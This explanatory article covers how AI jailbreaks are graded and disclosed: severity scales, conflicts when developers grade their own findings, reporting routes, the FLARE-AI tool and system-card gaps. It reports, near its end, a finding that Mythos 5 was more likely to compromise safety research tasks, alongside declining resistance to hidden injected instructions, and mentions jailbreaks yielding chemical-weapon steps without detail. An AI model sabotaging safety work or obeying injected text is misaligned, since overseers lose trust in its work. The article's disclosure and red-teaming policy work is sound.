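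CNAS suggested four different axes a few days earlier. Three roughly correspond to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, "depth", records whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, though it was the main difference between two of the UK institute's results on Fable 5. The institute developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours and, days later, partially succeeded in extending it to agent tasks.

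### Developers grading their own findings

Anthropic wrote the first draft of the scale within weeks of a dispute over its own product. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for capability gain, and a zero would make it CJS-0 however easy it was to reproduce. That grade may be correct, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has the most to lose from a high grade.

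Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, just as a vulnerability scoring system run by software vendors would. It would prefer the scale to be run by an outside body such as OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI weaknesses. The author is a founding member of that project, so he also has an interest in who runs the scale.

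Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, share the concern in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They point out that developers like to boast that their models have withstood outside red teams, which gives developers a reason to understate what those teams find. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. In its experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, choose their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other companies to join it, since a published scale at least lets outsiders challenge a grade.

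Anthropic's posts partly address this. The company calls the scale an early draft, invites criticism, and is writing it with Amazon, whose researchers made the disputed finding. The rule against lowering a grade also limits the company's discretion, but it offers little protection if the developer has already scored capability gain too low.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. The developer could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would record that it had done so. The developer would keep control of its product, but a habit of undergrading would be visible.

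In software security, companies have scored vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for nearly two decades, and many used the score alone to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that this was no better than picking vulnerabilities at random. The score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what the affected system does. Scoring a jailbreak by its technique alone has the same problem, because the same technique is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

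Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for jailbreaks graded most severe, and to have staff watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It has published no comparable deadline for the lower grades, where most findings will probably fall.

### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

Unlike contracted testers, researchers who come across a jailbreak often don't know whom to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that their terms varied with the subject.

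| Route | Who can use it | Terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Applicants whom the company accepts | Non-disclosure agreement; no publication without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment and no non-disclosure agreement; researchers may publish after agreeing the timing, and may tell other affected developers |
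| Google's in-product feedback | Any user | No acknowledgement, and no way to explain the method |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No promised response |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google told researchers that fixing such problems takes long-term work across disciplines, so it does not consider a disclosure programme the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

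Anthropic's open programme covers hacking, the subject of its dispute with the government, while its programme for weapons of mass destruction remains closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference better than the size of the risk does. Biological weapons may warrant more secrecy because a leaked answer could do lasting harm, but that justifies hiding only the prompts and answers, not the existence of a jailbreak or how long the company took to fix it.

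Strict agreements can also defeat their own purpose, because a researcher who won't sign one may post the jailbreak on social media or tell nobody. The GPT-5.5 biology bounty's terms drew complaints on the forum Hacker News, where one user wrote that a non-disclosure agreement in this field was "a lot to ask". Developers may also have a legal reason not to acknowledge a reported weakness, since a record of it could later help somebody sue them for negligence.

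Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

1. Limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period.
2. Publish the rules for grading severity.
3. Accept reports all year and on every serious kind of harm, instead of running bounties for a month or two on narrow subjects.
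4. Regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with other developers.

They would like an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work later. It would receive reports, grade them on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers would wait for a limited period before publishing, and the clearinghouse would pay them from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took, which no system card now reports. Because developers would fund the clearinghouse, it would still need protection from them, as any tester they pay does.

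### FLARE-AI and the software precedent

Part of such a clearinghouse already exists. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July. This free tool turns one description of a flaw into a standard report and can send it to several organisations. Its obvious use is reporting a jailbreak that works on many companies' models, because the finder would otherwise have to fill in a separate form for each.

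Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and counted 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 53 on one from the research organisation MITRE. Long forms discourage people from reporting, but short ones may leave out what the developer needs to reproduce the problem. For Claude, that includes the model, its version and whether the person used the website, the API or another company's product. Most of the 12 systems asked only for the model's name. FLARE-AI has 6 required fields and shows further questions depending on the answers. Its designers consulted 49 people at 32 organisations and had red teamers test it by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

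One recipient of FLARE-AI's reports is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. The university's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* says the center's experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers. They can also assign a flaw one of the public reference numbers used by the software industry. But FLARE-AI is still at the demonstration stage. Zhu and colleagues say that it delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them, and that no developer has to act on a report.

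In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute welcomed public programmes for reporting ways around AI safeguards. They based their advice on the NCSC's existing guidance for software flaws and the institute's experience judging Gray Swan's 2025 competition, according to Professional Security.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies advise developers to define clearly what counts as a success, fix known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. Sorting through the reports can take a lot of work. The agencies also warned that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer, and SpaceXAI's email address is a good example of this.

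The comparison with software works well for deadlines, credit and coordination between companies, but less well for repairs. An engineer can often correct a faulty line of code and confirm with a test that the flaw is gone. Retraining a classifier changes the odds that it blocks an attack, and usually the odds that it blocks harmless requests too, but a reworded attack may still succeed. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

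Publishing a full jailbreak can be dangerous even after a fix, because it may help attackers find a variant that endangers all users, whereas publishing a software flaw after the patch mostly endangers people who haven't updated. Researchers can avoid most of the danger from jailbreaks by withholding the prompts. The British agencies left open how public these programmes should be, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use.

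### What system cards leave out

Most readers learn how a developer handled outside findings from system cards, which are much better at describing attacks than repairs. The GPT-5.5 card gives the institute's six hours, but not what OpenAI changed, how long the change took, or whether it blocked more harmless requests. A useful entry for each serious finding would give details that wouldn't help an attacker: the date of the report, the severity and who graded it, the date of the fix, and who retested it and with what result.

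Simula compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how open the documents were and did not test the models. Outsiders could not reproduce some of the headline results because those results depended on Anthropic's internal test software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. A claim that a safeguard now works is just as hard to check if only the developer can run the test.

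Its clearest example of bad news in a reassuring setting was the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The models and their safeguards had also become worse at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read. Simula noted similar declines for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's documentation.

Simula also criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about test material that had got into its training data, and for a safeguard, hidden from users, that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks. Hidden safeguards are a particular problem for outside testers, because a red team that gets a poor answer may conclude that the model lacks the ability when a safeguard has weakened the response.

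Anthropic has since revised the card. Its safeguard for requests about developing frontier AI, apparently the one Simula meant, now passes those requests to an Opus model, as its other safeguards do. OpenAI also updated the GPT-5.5 card a day after publishing it, to add information about safeguards in the API. Anyone who relies on a system card therefore needs to record which version they read, and a retester needs to check that the safeguards it describes are still in use.
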